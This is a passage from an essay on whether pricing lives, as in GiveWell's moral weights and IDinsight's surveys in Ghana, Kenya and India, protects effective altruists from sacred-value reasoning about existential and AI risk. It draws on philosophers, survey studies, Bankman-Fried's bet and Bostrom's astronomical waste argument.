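In 2019 GiveWell paid IDinsight, a research organization that advises governments and charities, to survey people like those its grants serve. Interviewers questioned 1,820 people in four poor regions of Ghana and Kenya, as Redfern, Li and colleagues (2024) describe in *Lessons from Applying Value of Statistical Life and Alternate Methods*. Respondents consumed about $300 worth of goods a year on average, and more than half could not read and write.

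One set of questions measured the value of a statistical life, the price per expected death averted implied by what people pay for small reductions in the risk of dying. Interviewers described a new disease that would kill 20 in every 1,000 people over ten years, and a medicine that would lower the figure to 15. They asked respondents how much they would pay for it, in instalments over the ten years, for themselves and for one of their children. According to GiveWell's *Research on Moral Weights* (2019), people would pay about $204 on average to protect a child under five. Dividing by the reduction in risk gives the value of a statistical life:

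$204 ÷ 0.005 ≈ $40,800.

For people aged five and over, the value was about $33,800. IDinsight then divided each value by $286, its estimate of the cost of doubling one person's consumption for a year, and got moral weights of 143 and 118. Redfern and colleagues report higher dollar values because they adjust for local purchasing power.

These answers depend on an understanding of small probabilities, which many respondents lacked. Only about a third recognized at the first attempt that a risk of 1 in 100 is larger than one of 2 in 1,000. IDinsight gave everyone some training and based its estimates on the roughly 62 per cent who passed simpler tests. Even their answers were not proportional to the risk. People first offered a reduction of 10 in 1,000 would pay only about 50 per cent more than those first offered 5 in 1,000. The calculated value of a life would therefore have been lower if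 the main question had been about a larger reduction. Confusion about probability can explain this insensitivity to quantity, even though Baron and Spranca treated such insensitivity as a mark of protected values.

The interviewers also asked respondents to choose between programmes on behalf of their community, which required no probabilities. In a typical question, one programme saved six young children and gave $1,000 to each of 5 families, while the other saved five children and gave $1,000 to each of 10 families. Respondents first heard an explanation of cash transfers and listed ways the transfers might benefit a household. They then made three such choices, with varying numbers. If someone chose the extra child every time, the interviewers raised the alternative to 1,000 transfers and then to 10,000, which amounts to $10 million for one child's life.

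About 54 per cent of respondents switched to cash at some point, and 8 per cent chose cash every time. The other 38 per cent always chose lives, even over the $10 million. That share was 24 per cent in Kenya and 52 per cent in Ghana. IDinsight calls people who stick to one principle throughout "never-switchers".

One of the better tests for a sacred value is to offer more and more of an ordinary good until the person accepts the trade, and more than a third of the respondents never did. IDinsight's *Measuring people's preferences* reports that many respondents considered life inherently valuable, so that no amount of money could justify giving up the chance to save one. Many others pointed to what a child might go on to achieve, which could in principle justify a finite price.

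### The follow-up in Kenya and India

GiveWell suspected that the interview itself had produced some of these answers. In January 2025 it gave IDinsight $299,083 to review newer research and pilot better methods. IDinsight's *Advancing the measurement of beneficiary preferences through updated methods* describes the pilots, which took place in Kenya and in the Indian state of Uttar Pradesh. IDinsight planned to include about 100 people in each country, so the results are much less precise than those from 2019.

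To get more realistic answers, the researchers had respondents explain the questions back to them, warned them that people often answer hypothetical questions unrealistically, gave them time to think, and tested ways of rewarding truthful answers. None of this made people's preferences more consistent than in 2019. About a quarter of the Kenyan respondents said that no number of additional cash recipients would persuade them to give up saving one more child, almost exactly the same share as in Kenya six years earlier.

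Respondents refused even more often when the choice did not involve a death. Many would not name any number of cash recipients that would make them prefer cash to a programme against anaemia in children. Nearly everyone refused when the alternative to cash was access to family planning for a young woman who was not yet pregnant.

### How GiveWell turned refusals into finite numbers

GiveWell could not simply average these answers to get a price, because an average that includes even one infinite value is infinite. Turning the refusals into a finite number took several steps, starting with IDinsight's statistical model. The model assumed that all respondents shared one exchange rate between lives and cash, and estimated the rate that best fitted their choices. Redfern and colleagues used only each person's first three choices, because only people who had not yet switched went on to the larger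 offers. The estimate therefore left out the refusals of $10 million, and counted someone who would have switched at 1,000 transfers the same as someone who turned down 10,000.

The model's estimate of the value of a young child's life was about 91 transfers of $1,000, or $91,000. The estimate was very imprecise because so many people never switched. It was about $14,500 for Kenya alone and $201,000 for Ghana, where the standard error was more than six times the estimate. IDinsight's central figure for a young child, $65,906, is the midpoint of the results of its two methods.

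GiveWell then chose weights below all of the survey's figures. The table shows the value of averting one death, where one unit is the value of doubling consumption for a year.

| Source | Child under five | Person aged five or over |
|---|---|---|
| GiveWell staff, August 2019 | 48 | 85 |
| IDinsight, willingness to pay | 143 | 118 |
| IDinsight, choices between programmes | 318 | 167 |
| GiveWell, November 2019 | 100 | 100 |
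| GiveWell now, for deaths from malaria | 116 | 73 |

GiveWell chose 100 partly because a round number would signal imprecision, and set the weights equal because many people would find it reasonable to treat all deaths alike. An internal memo, which GiveWell (2020) later published in modified form, addresses the refusals. It grants that a valuation above $10 million "might be a true preference", and suggests that some respondents may have considered life too sacred to value in money, but concludes that such answers are "not helpful for resource allocation". It argues that if those answers were right about how the world should work, governments and other institutions in poorer countries ought to behave very differently.

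That last argument is a weak reply to the respondents, since governments may well be spending too little on saving lives. A better argument for a finite weight is that if a child's life had infinite value, GiveWell could never fund clubfoot treatment while any child remained at risk of dying. A funder that wants to support both clubfoot treatment and lifesaving programs has to limit the value it assigns to a life. This gives the funder a reason to use a finite number, but it doesn't show that the people who refused were mistaken about the value of a life.

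The number also depends on whose answers count. GiveWell had previously used the median answer among its staff. Across the two countries, the median respondent would accept some amount of cash and so has a finite price. But in Ghana, 52 per cent of respondents never switched to cash, so the median respondent there has no price within the range IDinsight offered.

GiveWell therefore put a price on life even though not everyone involved agreed that lives have one. It surveyed people in poverty, recognized that some of them might hold life sacred, and adopted a procedure that overrode their answer. The survey still had an influence, since the weight for a young child doubled. In *Measuring people's preferences as a case study in shifting power*, IDinsight credits the survey with moving money towards charities that save young children, but GiveWell reported that the new weights had no major effect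 on its allocations in 2019.

This matters for the protection hypothesis because it separates what an organization does from what its members feel. An organization can treat lives as comparable even if some of the people it consults or employs find the comparison repugnant. A published price for a life, or for a reduction in existential risk, does not show whether the people who calculated it regard what they priced as sacred. GiveWell's memo describes working on such questions as "difficult and uncomfortable, but necessary", which suggests that practice had not removed the discomfort.

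Overriding the refusals made no difference to the grant in Chad, because an infinite weight on life would also have favoured the medicine over cash. Even if GiveWell cut its weight on deaths to a quarter of the present figure and changed nothing else, the programme would still score about 6, because some of its benefit comes from higher incomes. The override matters more for programmes that raise incomes or treat disabilities, which could never compete with life-saving programmes if life had infinite weight. GiveWell's *IDinsight — Updated Beneficiary Preference Research and Pilots (2025)* acknowledges that the treatment of never-switchers strongly affects the weights. But GiveWell gave only a 15 per cent chance that a full new survey, if it funded one, would shift the value of a young child's life relative to consumption by more than half.

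### Sacred values or an artificial question

The refusals may reflect the interview more than the value respondents place on life. Nobody offers a village $10 million in exchange for one child, so some respondents may have seen no point in treating the choice as real. Some may also have wanted to look good. Choosing cash means telling a stranger that you would let a child die, and the hospital-administrator experiment showed that people judge someone harshly merely for hesitating over such a choice. GiveWell's *IDinsight — Beneficiary Preferences Survey (2019)* also describes earlier pilots in which answers changed a good deal with the wording of the question.

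Others refused because they distrusted cash. Redfern and colleagues found that some of the never-switchers doubted how the money would be handed out or used. In a related interview in IDinsight's *Ethical reasoning of survey respondents in Ghana and Kenya*, a Ghanaian woman given the pseudonym Patience preferred mosquito nets to cash because she expected families to waste the money on alcohol and food. She would not have trusted even herself with it. Her objection is about what cash achieves, so better evidence about cash transfers could answer it.

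Some people in the same interviews readily weighed saving lives against giving money. Attah, a Ghanaian farmer, would save a sick child rather than give money to the child's family, but would choose to give the money if the patient were an adult. Ali, a guard in Kenya, would give everything as cash because "poverty is a disease that is worse than malaria".

The near-universal refusals over family planning are the best evidence that the format was at fault. Far more people refused to trade access to contraception for cash than refused to trade a child's life for it. Few people would rank contraception above a child's life, so this result would be very strange if refusals measured how sacred something is. When IDinsight instead asked people what they would pay for family planning, after helping them imagine the situation, they engaged with the question.

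But confusion is unlikely to explain most of the refusals to trade lives. In the 2019 choices between lives and cash, 95 per cent of respondents picked the better programme when one was plainly superior, and 92 per cent gave the same answer when the interviewer repeated a question. The share of Kenyans who refused was about the same in 2025, despite the efforts to make the answers more realistic. Many respondents that year explained their refusals by appealing to duties that hold whatever the consequences.

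IDinsight leaves open whether people refused out of deep conviction or because they would not engage with the premise. The two explanations overlap, because Tetlock and colleagues would expect someone who holds a value sacred to refuse to consider a price for it. A respondent who rejects the question because it puts a price on a child is showing this sacred-value response, but she might instead reject it because she distrusts cash. The surveys do not establish how many people refused for each reason.

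IDinsight recommends that GiveWell rely on willingness-to-pay questions to compare deaths with consumption, since they give more usable answers. But those questions are poorly suited to detecting a sacred value, because a family living on a few hundred dollars a year per person can offer only a limited sum for medicine, however much it values a child. Even parents who would give everything they own to protect their child, and who think no amount of money could make up for the loss, would name a finite sum.

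## The argument that pricing protects against sacred-value reasoning

The protection hypothesis rests on an argument with three premises:

1. People who refuse to compare a cherished good with other goods make worse decisions about it.
2. Taking part in effective altruism makes people less prone to refuse.
3. The change carries over from subjects such as malaria and hen cages to the risk of an AI catastrophe.

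If all three are true, effective altruists should reason about AI risk better than equally worried people who never learned to put prices on things. But any of them could be false. Refusing to compare might sometimes be wise, effective altruism might just attract people who already liked to calculate, and someone willing to calculate the cost-effectiveness of bednets might still refuse to put a price on human survival.

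### What refusing to compare costs

Schubert and Caviola (2024), in *Effective Altruism and the Human Mind*, make the effective altruists' case for the first premise. They observe that people who compare prices before buying a car often give to a charity without asking what else the money could do. This is puzzling because one would expect people to take the most care over what they value most, and so to insist on saving as many lives as they can with the money they give. They attribute this behavior partly to sacred values. Because lives matter so much to people, they feel unable to put anyone last, so they avoid choosing.

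Doctors in the Rwandan civil war had more wounded than they could treat, so they passed over patients with little chance of survival to save others. Most people accept such triage when they can see the dying. Schubert and Caviola argue that a donor is in the same position, because money given to a weaker charity is no longer available to a stronger one, though the people who die as a result are far away.

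With a colleague, Jason Nemirow, they asked people how they would give $100 when one charity was highly effective and another was average. On a scale from 1 (definitely split the money) to 7 (definitely give it all to the better charity), the average answer was 3.22. It rose only to 4.83 when the researchers explained that giving everything to the better charity would do more good. In another study, 44 per cent of participants wanted to split $100 between two charities even though one was 100 times as effective as the other. If the weaker charity does one unit of good per dollar, an even split achieves

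50 × 100 + 50 × 1 = 5,050 units,

compared with 10,000 for giving everything to the stronger one. Splitting evenly loses almost half the good the donation could have done.

People also knowingly choose to save fewer lives. Peter Ubel and colleagues asked people to choose between two screening programmes for colon cancer. One would test half the population and save 1,100 lives, and the other would test everyone and save 1,000. Most laypeople, and even many experts in medical decision-making, preferred testing everyone because it seemed fairer.

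None of this shows that sacred values are to blame. Many of the people who split their donations believed that splitting did more good, perhaps because investors hear so often that they should diversify. And the people who preferred to screen everyone judged that equal treatment was worth 100 lives. Effective altruists dislike that trade-off, but making it is different from refusing to trade.

The case against refusing to make a trade-off is strongest when the same good is on both sides. Suppose a health ministry runs a programme that saves lives at $10,000 each and has turned down another that would save them at $3,000 each. Moving $30,000 from the first to the second would lose three lives and save ten. Anyone can see that this is an improvement by counting lives, without deciding what a life is worth in money. Very few people would defend refusing to count in such a case. Trades between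 lives and other goods are more contentious, and philosophers have defended refusing those.

### Philosophical defences of refusal

The idea that "to compare is to destroy" owes much to Joseph Raz, who developed it in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986). Raz calls two options incommensurable if neither is better than the other and they are not equally good. A small improvement to one option can show that they are not equal. Suppose someone considers a career in law neither better nor worse than a career in music. An extra $1,000 a year would improve the legal career, but might still not make it better than the musical one. If the two careers had been equally good, any improvement to the legal career would have made it the better option.

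Raz also argues that some goods exist only for people who refuse to exchange them for money. Many married people would be indignant if someone offered to pay them to stay away from their spouse for a month, although they might accept a job that involved a month's travel. Someone who seriously considered the offer would lack an attitude that this kind of companionship requires, but he wouldn't be misjudging how much companionship is worth.

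This view undercuts GiveWell's argument that anyone who funds malaria prevention instead of cash transfers has implicitly ranked the two. According to Raz, a person can choose law over music without judging it better. But GiveWell makes such choices repeatedly and with other people's money. If it traded lives against income at one rate in Chad and a very different rate in Nigeria, it could rearrange its grants to save more lives and also provide more income for the poor. A funder therefore has good reason to adopt a consistent rate, even if no rate is the true one.

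In *Value in Ethics and Economics* (1993), Elizabeth Anderson argues that people value different goods in different ways, not just to different degrees. We use a tool, admire a painting, respect a stranger and love a friend. A market price suits things we use, because it treats them as replaceable by anything that does the same job. Anderson therefore objects to economists who infer the value of a life from the extra pay that people accept for dangerous work. In her view, someone who takes a risky job to support her family is meeting a responsibility, so her extra pay doesn't measure how much she values her life.

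Neither defence extends easily to human survival. Putting a price on a friendship can damage it, because a friendship consists partly in how two friends regard each other. Human survival does not consist in anyone's attitudes, so estimating the cost of lowering extinction risk does not change the risk. Anderson's argument applies a little better, since setting a price might express disrespect for the people at risk. But a funder that respects those people still has to decide how much to spend on protecting them, and it cannot work out the amount from respect alone.

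A more practical defence of the taboo on gambling with everyone's lives is that it may restrain companies and governments, and that openly discussing the right price could weaken it. This defence depends on the taboo's effects, so it would fail if the taboo restrained nobody.

The philosopher Alice Crary goes further in *Against 'Effective Altruism'*, rejecting the idea that anyone can work out how to do the most good. Effective altruists try to reason impartially, as if from no particular point of view. Crary, drawing on Elizabeth Anscombe, Philippa Foot and Iris Murdoch, holds that some values are real but visible only to people with the right sensitivities, so a detached observer will miss them. In her view, acting well means responding properly to the situation, sometimes by promoting other people's wellbeing and sometimes by giving people what they are owed. Someone who rightly gives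 people what they are owed hasn't accepted a worse outcome for the sake of a principle, because outcomes can't be ranked as better or worse independently of morality.

Crary thinks this mistake has practical consequences. In 2019 Animal Charity Evaluators, which rates animal charities by effective altruist principles, gave high ratings to eight farmed-animal groups. Six worked mainly to improve conditions within industrial farming, and only two to change the system. The evaluator explained that it was more confident in its estimates of short-term effects. Crary warns that such ratings may help preserve the industry that causes the suffering.

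Effective altruists have mostly conceded that they relied too heavily on what trials can measure, but they reply that they can evaluate political campaigns too. Some also dismiss Crary's philosophical objection as self-indulgent, a wish to preserve one's own integrity even if that means doing wrong. Crary thinks this misreads her objection, which is about what a detached observer can perceive. A better reply is that the comparison can include justice alongside welfare and give it as much weight as it deserves. She would reject this too, because she denies that a common scale exists.

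Even readers who do not accept all of Crary's view can accept that people may refuse a particular trade because the comparison leaves out something important, such as a right or the long-term effects of a political campaign. In that case the refusal is evidence, and may be the only evidence, that the model is incomplete. The first premise is therefore too strong as it stands, although refusing to count lives does waste lives.

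### Sam Bankman-Fried and the danger of pricing everything

Sam Bankman-Fried founded the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and the trading firm Alameda Research. By 2022, according to the careers organization 80,000 Hours, he was the biggest single source of funding committed to effective altruist and longtermist projects. That January, in the Conversations with Tyler episode *Sam Bankman-Fried on Arbitrage and Altruism* (2022), the economist Tyler Cowen described a hypothetical game with a 51 per cent chance that a second Earth would appear elsewhere and a 49 per cent chance that everything would vanish. Cowen asked whether he would play, and whether he would keep playing, double or nothing.

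Bankman-Fried added some caveats, for instance that the two Earths must not interact, but he accepted the bet. If each Earth is worth 1, the expected value of one round is

0.51 × 2 + 0.49 × 0 = 1.02,

which is better than the 1 he started with. The same is true of every later round, so someone guided only by expected value never stops. After ten rounds the expected value is 1.02¹⁰ ≈ 1.22 Earths, but the probability that anything is left is 0.51¹⁰ ≈ 0.0012, or about 1 in 840. All of the expected value comes from that remote chance, in which there would be 1,024 Earths. When Cowen suggested that the game would end in nonexistence, Bankman-Fried answered that it might instead end in an enormously valuable existence.

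FTX collapsed that November, and a jury later convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud. At his trial, Caroline Ellison, who had run Alameda, testified that he talked the same way in private. According to The Block's *Inside the trial*, she recalled him saying he would flip a coin that might destroy the world if winning would make the world "more than twice as good". Michigan Public (2023) reported her testimony that he ran his businesses the same way. In 2021, for example, he wanted Alameda to put $3 billion into speculative startup investments.

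By the tests for a sacred value, Bankman-Fried did not hold the world sacred, because he put a finite value on it and was willing to trade it. If the protection hypothesis is right that pricing keeps people open to trade-offs, he is a striking example, but his case also shows that someone can be open to a trade and still judge it badly. A person who considered the world off limits would have turned Cowen down without calculating, and most people would say that person had chosen better.

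However, accepting a gamble in a thought experiment does not commit anyone to taking customers' money, and MacAskill and Pummer's definition of effective altruism excludes doing good by such means. Ellison's testimony connects Bankman-Fried's attitude to risk with his investments, but it can't show that philosophy led him to commit fraud, since greed or ambition would have been enough. 80,000 Hours, which had presented him as a positive example of an ambitious career, withdrew its endorsement within days of the collapse.

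Effective altruists can also reject the bet without declaring the world priceless. Suppose that a second Earth would add *x* to the value of the first. The bet is then worth taking only if

0.51 × (1 + *x*) > 1, which means *x* > 0.96.

Anyone who thinks a second Earth would be worth even 5 per cent less than the first should decline. But not every effective altruist can use this reply. Schubert and Caviola hold that the hundredth life saved is worth as much as the first, so saving a number of people for certain is no better than a 50 per cent chance of saving twice as many. That principle leads very close to Bankman-Fried's answer when applied to whole planets. But they are discussing charitable donations, where a failed project leaves the rest of the world intact, and they note that some philosophers think risk aversion can be justified.

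About two months before FTX collapsed, GiveWell co-founder Holden Karnofsky published a warning called *EA is about maximization, and maximization is perilous*. He argued that maximizing one thing means putting everything else aside for it, which is a terrible idea unless you are sure you have picked the right thing. Effective altruists want to maximize "good", but they can't define or measure it, and they disagree about what it is. Some believe the future is better the more people it contains, while others believe nearly the opposite. Karnofsky also worried that if even a fifth of the movement's utilitarians concluded that lying for a good cause was justified, the movement would become noticeably dishonest, and the rest might find it harder to stay honest.

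He thought that most effective altruists avoided these dangers, but he credited their moderation and their mixture of ordinary values, not the movement's core ideas. One reader countered that the wish to be liked, to live a normal life and to avoid embarrassing the movement already pushes members strongly towards moderation, so the greater danger is that they forget what is valuable about maximizing.

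Karnofsky acknowledged that he would have trouble being comfortable with any argument against honesty, even a seemingly good one. This resembles a mild protected value, though he has spent much of his career comparing charities. If he is right about why the movement mostly behaves well, effective altruists depend on commitments they did not get from calculation. Pricing may keep them from neglecting quantities, but they need something else to keep them from trusting a bad model too much.

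### Who becomes an effective altruist

Effective altruists do differ from other people in their willingness to make hard choices about whom to help. Schubert, Caviola, David Althaus and Joshua Lewis surveyed 534 Americans and found that attitudes towards effective altruism's moral ideas fell into two clusters. They call the first expansive altruism, a willingness to make sacrifices for others, including distant strangers, future people and animals. The second is effectiveness-focus, a willingness to choose whatever helps most, even if it seems unfair or one's feelings favour something else. The two were only weakly related, with a correlation of 0.23, where 1 is a perfect match.

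The researchers then gave the same questions to 226 effective altruists. Their effectiveness-focus averaged 6.0 out of 7, compared with 4.4 among the general public and 4.2 in a survey of 938 students at New York University. Of the effective altruists, 81 per cent scored at least 5 on both scales, while only 14 per cent of the public and 12 per cent of the students did.

Such a gap could come from selection, where people already comfortable with calculation join the movement, or from training, where joining makes people more comfortable with calculation. The protection hypothesis holds only if training explains at least part of the gap, because if selection explains all of it, the habit of pricing has not protected anybody.

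The surveys show that selection is at work. Among members of the public who read a short introduction to effective altruism, those who already had a stronger effectiveness-focus liked it considerably more (a correlation of 0.49). Selection could also account for the whole gap. About 3 per cent of the public scored at least 6 on both scales. That would amount to several million American adults, far more than the movement has ever had as members, so it could have recruited all its members from that group without changing anyone's mind.

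A comparison of different kinds of altruist supports the same conclusion. *Reasoning and empathy are not competing but complementary features of altruism* (Law, Syropoulos and colleagues, 2026) studied 119 effective altruists, 65 people who had donated an organ to a stranger, and 176 members of the public. The effective altruists generally stood out for their reasoning ability and the organ donors for their empathy. Yet both groups were more approving than the public of people who did more good by helping distant strangers instead of someone closer to them, and the two groups did not differ from each other. Donating an organ involves no practice in cost-effectiveness analysis, so people can evidently come to accept such choices without it. The study compared the groups at one time, so its data cannot show whether joining the effective altruism movement changed its members.

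These surveys also leave out the most relevant kind of trade, which is exchanging lives for money, comfort or economic growth. The six statements that measure effectiveness-focus are about helping more people instead of fewer, or doing more good instead of less. One example is that it can be right not to help one person if that makes it possible to help a larger number. These trade-offs are all routine or tragic, so someone could score high and still hold life sacred.

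### Whether practice changes people

Experiments are a better way to detect the effects of training, and Schubert and Caviola found no lasting change in the one closest to the question. They taught participants the principle that one should choose the option that saves more lives. Most agreed that it applied both to saving ten drowning children instead of one and to choosing a more effective malaria charity over a less effective HIV charity. But when participants later chose between other charities without a reminder of the principle, they gave no more effectively than people who had never heard of it.

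Other kinds of moral teaching sometimes work. In a study by Eric Schwitzgebel, Bradford Cokelet and Peter Singer, more than 1,000 philosophy students spent a week on either the ethics of eating meat or the ethics of charitable giving. Afterwards, 43 per cent of the first group thought it wrong to eat factory-farmed meat, compared with 29 per cent of the second. The share of the first group's cafeteria purchases containing meat fell from 52 to 45 per cent. The lessons on charity had no similar effect, and may have made students less willing to give up luxuries. Karen Huang, Joshua Greene and Max Bazerman studied a question closer to effective altruism's concerns. They asked people to imagine not knowing which of those affected they would be, which made them somewhat more willing to choose the option that saved more people. The effect was small, and nobody knows whether it lasted.

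All these lessons were short, whereas effective altruists spend years among people who discuss such trade-offs. A failed lesson in an online experiment is therefore weak evidence about the movement. An experiment would settle the matter if it offered places on a long introductory course by lottery and measured every applicant's willingness to trade lives for other goods before the course and a year after it. Schubert and Caviola call for studies of semester-long teaching, since researchers have rarely studied whether arguments make people help more effectively.

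Another argument for training rests more on the movement's rules than on its members' psychology. In *Effective Altruism: How Big Should the Tent Be?*, the philosopher Amy Berg (2018) argues that effective altruism depends on judging every donation by one objective standard, how much it promotes the impartial good. She contrasts this with a movement that would help people pursue whatever values they already hold. In one of her examples, Beatriz donates to protect reproductive rights in the United States. If Congress guaranteed everyone access to care, Beatriz might stop giving, while someone committed to the impartial good would move on to the next cause.

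Effective altruists intend the common standard to have this effect. Berg cites the Effective Altruism Foundation's warning that emotional attachment to a cause can make it harder to evaluate causes objectively, and Robert Wiblin's concern that a looser standard would remove peer pressure to change approach. Such a norm might work even on people who are still attached to a cause, because they would have to justify their plans to colleagues. But Berg describes the norm's purpose, and showing that members switch causes would require evidence about their behaviour.

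### How observers judge people who calculate

Tetlock's hospital administrator looked bad for taking a long time to weigh a child's life against money. Donors who calculate face a similar judgment. *Does maximizing good make people look bad?* (Montealegre, Bush and colleagues, 2025) reports seven studies comparing people who deliberate about the cost-effectiveness of charities with people who empathize with the recipients. Participants considered the deliberators less moral and less appealing as friends or other social partners. People also foresaw this reaction. When the researchers drew attention to reputation, participants became more likely to choose causes that evoked empathy but achieved less for the money.

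Observers also dislike helpers who consider what they will have to give up. *Acting without considering personal costs signals trustworthiness in helpers but not punishers* describes five experiments confirming that people trust helpers more if they act without weighing the personal sacrifice, because unhesitating help seems to come from a genuine wish to do good. *Type and amount of help as predictors for impression of helpers* reviews research finding that people usually consider help more moral when it is painful or demanding, even if it benefits the recipients no more. For example, they are more willing to sponsor a friend's fundraising if the friend has to suffer for it.

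This penalty makes selection more likely. If calculating about charity makes a person look cold, those who do it openly will tend to be people who care less what others think, or whose friends already calculate. Apart from selection and training, it is also possible that effective altruism reverses the penalty, so that members gain respect by stating a price for a life. Karnofsky had noticed some people showing off how little moderation they would accept. A member who states such a price might privately find the comparison as repugnant as anyone else would, and might be unwilling to make it among colleagues who admired something different. Researchers would need anonymous answers from effective altruists to separate conviction from performance.

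### Hanson's theory and the sacred method

In *We See The Sacred From Afar, To See It The Same*, the economist Robin Hanson (2023) offers a reason to doubt that a community can do without sacred values. He gathered 68 features that people associate with the sacred, grouped them into seven themes, and explains most of them with two hypotheses. The first, from the sociologist Émile Durkheim, is that sharing a view of sacred things binds a group together. The second draws on construal level theory, a theory from psychology which holds that people think about distant things in simple, abstract terms and about nearby things in detail.

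Hanson connects the two using the example of medicine. Someone who is ill sees her treatment up close, with all its side effects and uncertainties, while a healthy friend sees only the outline, so they may well disagree about it. If both look at medicine as though from a distance, they will see the same thing and can be united by it, but neither will examine it properly. Hanson believes Americans view medicine this way, and so spend heavily on it without checking critically whether the treatments work.

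If this theory is right, pricing one good after another would not remove a group's need for something sacred, but would only affect what the group chose. Effective altruists form a close community, with shared pledges and conferences, so the theory predicts that they hold something sacred. Human survival would suit the role because it is abstract, it concerns everyone, and hardly anyone has close experience of it that might contradict the shared view. With a bednet programme, people have to keep looking at details such as delivery costs and death rates. But Hanson built his general theory to fit a list of known features, and it does not predict which value a particular group will choose, so it can only suggest where to look.

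In *Efficiency Is Sacred*, Hanson proposes another candidate, economic efficiency, which he argues is unusually safe to revere. Economists call one policy more efficient than another if people would pay more in total to have it, taking account of all its effects and everything people care about. Idealizing most things means ignoring their details, but efficiency includes all the details by definition. Refusing to trade it away also does little harm, since every trade-off is already part of it. Hanson says he greatly reveres efficiency and that at least some people can treat it as sacred.

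A reader of his post objected that people show what is sacred to them by making sacrifices for it, and that a sacrifice is a loss of efficiency. But donors who give up a favourite charity for a more effective one are making a sacrifice for effectiveness. Econlib (2010) had published a more serious objection long before, in reply to Hanson's claim that efficiency gets everyone more of what they want. The objection was that efficiency helps people who want the efficient outcome and hurts those who don't. Treating efficiency as neutral among all values therefore overlooks the people whose values lose.

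Effective altruists use a somewhat different standard from willingness to pay, which gives the rich more influence because they have more to spend. GiveWell, for example, counts doubling a poor person's consumption as equal in value to doubling anyone else's. But effective altruists depend on the same idealization, a perfect measure of the good that includes everything that matters. The models they use include only what somebody thought to put in. A person who revered the method might assume that the model is as complete as the ideal, and treat criticism of the model as an attack on reason itself.

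So a community may hold the method of comparison sacred while pricing everything else. The libertarians in Tetlock's study, who saved their outrage for people wanting to restrict free exchange, came close to this. Effective altruists who held the method sacred would probably respond with contempt to anyone who said that some things should have no price, and would ignore considerations that nobody had quantified. Crary complains that the movement's champions mostly behave as though they have no serious critics. But GiveWell calls its moral weights a tool and not an absolute truth, and Karnofsky described the movement's central idea as perilous on the movement's own forum. People who held the method sacred would be unlikely to speak of it like that, though leaders may be more relaxed about it than their followers.

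Reverence for comparison might even support the protection hypothesis, because members who considered it shameful to leave any cause out of the comparison would object if someone tried to exempt AI risk. But this safeguard would fail if the accepted method of comparison always put existential risk so far ahead that no other cause could outrank it. Members could then revere both the method and the cause without noticing which one they were defending.

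### Whether the habit carries over to AI risk

Even if effective altruism trains people to compare lives with money, they might still make an exception for AI, because people often reason differently about different subjects. Schubert and Caviola's participants accepted a principle about saving lives but did not apply it to the next set of charities. The fundamentalists in Tetlock's experiments took offence at speculation about how Jesus would have turned out without a father, but did not object to the same question about an ordinary child.

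Pricing health programs also differs from pricing work on AI risk. An analyst at GiveWell combines a cost per child with a death rate and the measured effect of a medicine, and later evidence can show that the answer was wrong. Nobody has a measured death rate for AI catastrophes or a trial of what prevents them, so someone who becomes skilled at pricing with good data may have little use for that skill here. Effective altruists have also learned some rules that apply only to existential risk, such as Nick Bostrom's Maxipok, the rule that altruists should maximize the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe. Practice with such a rule would not make anyone better at comparing an existential catastrophe with other losses.

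The people who work on AI risk are also not always the ones who compared global health charities. Someone can join the movement because of AI, work on nothing else and never estimate the cost-effectiveness of a bednet. That person's job, friends and reputation may come to depend on the cause, which is the kind of attachment that effective altruists warn donors about. Switching malaria charities is much easier than concluding that your career addresses a smaller problem than you had thought.

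Urgency could make people either more or less willing to compare ways of doing good. Schubert and Caviola observe that people accept triage more readily in emergencies than in ordinary giving. Those who expect an AI catastrophe within a few years may see themselves in an emergency, and so be unusually willing to compare safety projects and drop the weaker ones. But triage also means setting aside less pressing cases, so the same sense of emergency could lead people to dismiss any comparison of AI with malaria as a distraction.

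Bankman-Fried shows that the habit can carry over, since he readily applied a trader's reasoning to the survival of the world. But he is only one person, and he had learned to think about bets on Wall Street as well as in effective altruism. To get evidence about the movement, researchers would need to ask the same people the same kind of question in both domains. They could ask effective altruists how much extra income for the poor would outweigh one child's life, and then how much would outweigh a small reduction in the risk of extinction, raising the offer each time until the person accepted or had refused every amount. It would suggest a sacred value if people who readily accepted an offer in the first case refused every offer in the second, and explained this by something other than the difficulty of estimating the risk.Simply demanding a much higher amount in the second case would not,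 because far more is at stake.

Such a study should also include people who are just as worried about AI but have no connection with effective altruism. If practice in pricing makes people more willing to name a price, effective altruists should be more willing than this group, and those who have spent years evaluating charities should be more willing than those who came straight to AI. If selection explains the difference, experience should matter little once the researchers account for how comfortable people were with calculation before they joined effective altruism.

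Without such a study, the behavior of effective altruists offers indirect evidence. Evidence for the third premise would include funders measuring AI grants and health grants on a common scale, moving money when an estimate changed, and, to a lesser degree, offering prizes for arguments against their own views. These practices can show that an organization compares causes, but they are weaker evidence that its members learned to do so from pricing bednets.

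## Overwhelming importance and exemption from comparison

The best-known argument for putting existential risk above every other cause is itself a comparison. The philosopher Nick Bostrom set it out in 2003 in "Astronomical Waste", which opens with the cost of delay. Bostrom supposed that our local supercluster of galaxies has about ten trillion stars and that each could support ten billion people. A civilization that settled them all would number 10²³ people, so every second of delay costs more than ten trillion possible lives. This seems to make faster technological progress more valuable than almost anything else. But galaxies last for billions of years, and nothing people do today is likely to shift the date of settlement by more than decades, while extinction would forfeit the whole future. If that future lasts a billion years, one percentage point of extra safety is worth

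0.01 × 1,000,000,000 = 10,000,000 years of delay.

For anyone who wants to maximize total welfare, Bostrom concluded, reducing existential risk should be "priority number one, two, three and four".

The argument does not need other galaxies. The philosopher David Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, examines a more modest sum that Bostrom published ten years later. Suppose that humanity never leaves Earth, numbers one billion people and survives for another billion years. That makes 10¹⁸ years of life, or 10¹⁶ lives of a hundred years each. Lowering the risk of extinction by one-millionth of a percentage point then saves, in expectation,

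10¹⁶ × 10⁻⁸ = 10⁸ lives,

or 100 million. GiveWell's bednet grants save a life for roughly $4,000, so saving 100 million people that way would cost $400 billion, if bednet programmes could absorb so much. A donor who accepts Bostrom's assumptions should therefore pay up to $400 billion for this tiny cut in risk before turning to bednets. Nobody has to call human survival priceless to reach that result. The price is finite, but so high that few rival uses of money could ever beat it.

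Much depends on whose welfare counts. On a person-affecting view, only the interests of people who exist or will exist anyway matter, so failing to create new people is no loss. If we count just the eight billion people alive today, the same cut saves 80 lives, and bednets could save as many for $320,000. Bostrom acknowledged in 2003 that someone with this view should rank extinction alongside poverty and disease, as a very important concern but not a completely dominating one. But he added that if people now alive might reach an enormously long and happy life through advanced technology, they have to weigh safety against speed, a question he returned to in 2026.

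### Maxipok, dominance and exemption

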